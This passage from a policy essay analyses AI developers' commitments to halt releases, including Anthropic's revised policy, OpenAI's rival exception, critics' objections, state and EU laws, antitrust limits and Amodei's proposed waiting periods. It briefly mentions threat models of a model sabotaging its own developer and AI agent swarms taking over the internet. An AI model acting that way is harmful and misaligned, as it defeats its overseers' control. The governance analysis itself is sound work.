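| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it | It does not promise a delay |

"Highly capable" refers to the threshold for automated research, so a biological alarm like the invented developer's would not trigger either delay. A larger gap appears in a close race with one careless rival. Anthropic would then have neither a clear lead nor uniformly careful competitors, so it would not have to delay. The company gave this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy. Even when Anthropic is ahead, the promised halt can last only as long as the lead. If the company is three months ahead and the repairs take five, the commitment may lapse two months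 before they are finished.

Karnofsky regards these commitments mainly as signals of intent, since a company rarely knows what its rivals have built or how well they protect it. Placing outside evaluators in every company could provide some of that information. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving evaluators the same access as an employee. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman then made the same commitment for OpenAI.

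Since April 2025, OpenAI has had its own exception, under which it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to rigorously confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

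The public acknowledgement would let outsiders count these exceptions, as they can count waivers. Staying ahead of the rival is a weaker protection, because it ties OpenAI's standard to its least careful competitor. If the rival blocks 80% of dangerous requests, a company that used to block 99% could drop to 85% and still be ahead. Only the condition on overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met it.

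### Karnofsky's case against the promise

Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea in 2023 and later pushed for the new policy for about a year. His main complaint is that the old promise put pressure on the people who assessed risk. If they had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down, which would have hurt the company badly. He does not think they made unreasonable judgments, but he felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. Under the new policy, a risk report can describe a serious danger without stopping the company's work, so the people who write it have less reason to play the danger down.

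Karnofsky also argues that staff who think a rigid requirement is unreasonable will look for the easiest way to satisfy only its wording. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard had a related problem, because employees disagreed about what it required. Some believed it required protection even against skilled colleagues with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others believed it did not cover such colleagues, and he thinks the company could probably have met this narrower standard without some of the work it did.

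Karnofsky wants to reduce risk as much as possible for a given amount of damage to the business. The old policy's next levels would probably have required protection against state-backed thieves, perhaps within two years. He saw no way to provide it without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. Less careful companies would have moved ahead in the meantime. He expected pausing alone to make Anthropic look alarmist while the evidence was still ambiguous, and to help its rivals raise money and recruit.

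Goals that staff could reach worked better. For example, the requirement for filters that withstand attack brought many departments together on work that might otherwise have stalled. Karnofsky compares this to a runner, who will finish a 5-kilometre race faster by aiming for a personal best than for a world record. He still thinks pausing alone could be right in some circumstances, which he has described in a private document, but he doubts he could turn them into a reliable rule.

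His account of the pressure is valuable because he worked under the rule. But Anthropic could also have relieved that pressure by keeping the pause and letting outside reviewers decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. This would not have answered his objection about cost, whose strength depends on how much danger one company would remove by halting alone. The comparison with a runner is weaker, because a runner who misses a world record harms nobody, while a company can reach every achievable goal and still release a dangerous model.

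### What the critics think Anthropic broke

Few critics argue that Anthropic should pause just because it once promised to. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, calls the old policy unworkable but thinks the company should answer for breaking its word. He recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Some told him they were ready to pause if they could not secure the company's systems against state-backed hackers.

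Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, once publicly rebuked a sceptic for doubting that the policy made clear when the company would pause. He now says he was explaining the conditions for a pause, not promising that they would never change. Mowshowitz accepts that the policy allowed revisions, but thinks this made "commitment" a misleading word for it.

Other people had acted on the promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, argues that Anthropic and its staff used it to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, concedes that the policy played some role in recruitment, and that he and many colleagues made it sound more ironclad than it was. He disputes the point about regulation, saying the company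 meant its commitments to show legislators what they could require. Thomas also disclosed that staff could read about plans for something like the new policy as early as January 2025, so for the next year outsiders were relying on a promise that the company was already reconsidering.

The broader charge is that a rule which a company drops when it becomes expensive was never a priority. Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, objects that Anthropic says it cannot commit alone when "will not" would be more accurate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of AI development, recalls AI companies breaking every expensive safety promise when the time came to keep it, with one exception. He credits Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, with turning down higher offers for his company and choosing Google and an ethics board, but adds that Google did not keep its promises about the board. The timing gives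 the charge some support, because Anthropic made the change in the month when it was struggling to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached its threshold for automated research. For a model at that threshold, the old policy would have required a written case that the company had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

Anthropic later accepted costly delays that no written rule required, which counts against the charge. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at real cost. A six-week delay is some evidence against him, though Anthropic chose its length.

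Williams and Freund, who assessed the change for the research organisation GovAI, disliked it at first but later changed their minds. They compare three choices: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly. They prefer the last, partly because a company relying on the escape clause would have a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. But they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitment without the new risk reports. A real pause would also have attracted far more attention than a report that admits a danger and justifies proceeding.

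Critics' most practical point is that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as requiring board approval before releasing models above a certain ability or guaranteeing a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. Competition does not make either measure much more expensive, so it is no reason to leave them out.

### What could bind every developer

A law that applied to all developers would remove much of the penalty for stopping alone. The table sets out the main candidates.

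| Measure | Force | Can it compel a halt? |
|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Not directly; a developer must follow its own published framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
| European Union's AI Act | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, for models on the European market |
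| EU code of practice | A voluntary way to show compliance with the act | Signatories agree to proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Recommendations | No |
| Paris Call | Voluntary pledge | No |
| Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait | Proposal for a law | It would delay one use of a new model, not its release |

California's Senate Bill 53 can make a halt rule enforceable if a developer puts one in its framework. The developer in the example would then break the law by launching on 1 March. But the maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which the developer loses in 34 minutes of delay, and it would take $600 million to change its decision. The duty to follow their frameworks also gives companies a reason to keep them vague. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for the California law, so a promise in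 its main safety policy may not carry the same legal force.

New York came closer to requiring a halt. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments Governor Hochul negotiated removed this ban.

The European fines are large enough to matter. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, 3% of a year's revenue is about $2 billion. But a developer could withhold a model from Europe and release it elsewhere. The code of practice has a clearer halt rule than the American laws, though each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

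American officials have also stopped releases without a dedicated AI law. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers because officials found that it had similar capabilities. A government can therefore halt a model quickly and apply similar limits to a competitor. But developers cannot plan for a halt unless they know what will trigger it, and export controls exist to keep technology from foreigners, not to protect the public from every hazard.

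The other pledges lack even that power. Amodei describes the White House accord as advocating steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Six AI and chip companies also signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House on 29 September, which Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* describes as voluntary and nonbinding. Six countries and ten companies, including France, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call in November. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so a company that stopped under the pledge would still face its largest competitors.

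### The employees' letter and the antitrust problem

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement about the same dilemma. It says that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace progress together. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but does not ask any company to stop.

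The letter's signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, Anthropic's chief executive. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, said the letter helped establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. In an assurance game, a developer that learns of its rivals' fears has more reason to expect them to stop, so this knowledge can change what it does. It does not help in a prisoner's dilemma. Hassabis backed Amodei's September call to slow down, but Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

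An agreement between the companies to slow down could be illegal, because antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. Such agreements can leave customers paying more or getting less. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to such an agreement. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

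The subscribers would have to show that the companies agreed, because American courts do not treat similar behaviour as illegal by itself. A halt rule that one company adopts and applies alone is therefore fairly safe legally. A promise to stop if a named rival stops is riskier, because it looks more like an offer to agree. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

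The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered a Chamber question in November opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. Guidance could make it safe to share test methods and warnings. An agreement on when to stop would need firmer protection. If a law sets the waiting period instead, companies can obey it without agreeing among themselves.

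### Amodei's proposals for legislation

Amodei's November essay proposes such a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists its elements: risk assessments before training or internal deployment, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, embedded evaluators, a waiting period, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing. With the power to block models, the government could compel a halt. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants federal law mainly to set minimum requirements that states could exceed.

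The waiting period would be a longer, compulsory version of Anthropic's 14-day wait, lasting 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it. If every model must help build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference in length to competition and pressure from investors. A wait that applied to every American developer would remove some of that competitive pressure.

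Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that once AI can improve itself, it might need only six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level of ability. Six 14-day waits would add 12 weeks, while six 90-day waits would add about 18 months. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks even the longer waits would let progress accelerate dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to the testing regime because nobody can reliably tell from a model's tests how dangerous it will become. They fear that companies would continue dangerous work with official approval.

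Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. The only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft in October, which would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. Anthropic could answer him by publicly supporting a bill with the stronger powers in Amodei's essay.

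The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go further. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. It would force every American developer to halt, but not foreign ones.

### China, and whether the danger is real

Critics of an American halt usually object that China would catch up. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. Amodei himself opposes a full pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He estimates that American companies are at most six to twelve months ahead. If the law imposed a 90-day wait on two successive generations and nothing slowed Chinese developers, the waits could use up a six-month lead. The real loss would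 probably be smaller, because companies could keep using older models for research.

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei responds by proposing other ways to protect the lead, including tighter controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better security against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. A release halt may help prevent this because competitors cannot use the unreleased model to generate training data.

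These measures make an agreement with China harder to reach. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) reports that China suspects the American calls to slow down are a coordinated effort to stop it from catching up, and restrictions on chips give it a reason to think so. The same article favours delaying releases while research continues, as drug companies do, which would give up less of the lead than pausing training. The hypothetical developer needs only a release delay for the biological hazard, but that would not be enough for a model that sabotages the company from inside.

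Other opponents think the companies exaggerate the danger, either to advertise their products or to bring in rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video startup Argil, argues that incumbents would write the rules for frontier developers and shut others out. He also complains that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would have the power to stop AI.

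The commercial motive is real, but Anthropic's large computing commitments also give it a strong reason to avoid halts. Common Dreams reports that about 80% of those commitments are non-cancellable. The break-in at Hugging Face happened regardless of who benefits from discussing it, but it does not establish Amodei's further claim that a similar swarm of AI agents might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

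A halt rule depends less on settling this dispute than a general slowdown does. If the dangers are exaggerated, a well-chosen trigger will seldom be met, and the rule's main drawback will be false alarms. A fixed waiting period delays every frontier model, including the harmless ones.

### A clause for the invented developer

The hypothetical developer's halt rule can include a clause about rivals. That clause should cover only misuse by customers, and should require a waiver from the board rather than apply automatically. A rival's launch is relevant to the biological hazard because a terrorist may already be able to get the same help elsewhere, but it does not make a model that sabotages its own developer any safer.

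The board could consider a waiver only after the rival has released its model, since any company can claim that a competitor is about to release one. Outside testers would have to show that the rival's model gives novices comparable help and that its filters are no harder to get round. They would also estimate how much risk the developer's own release would add. If they put the added risk at a quarter of the $19 billion, releasing would cause almost $5 billion of expected harm to save $1.2 billion, and the board should refuse the waiver.

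If the board grants the waiver, it should publish its reasons on the same day, as OpenAI's clause would require, and tell the government that it is releasing a model it would otherwise have held back. The repairs should continue, and the waiver should expire after the four weeks they need. If the rival withdraws its model before then, the developer should withdraw its own.
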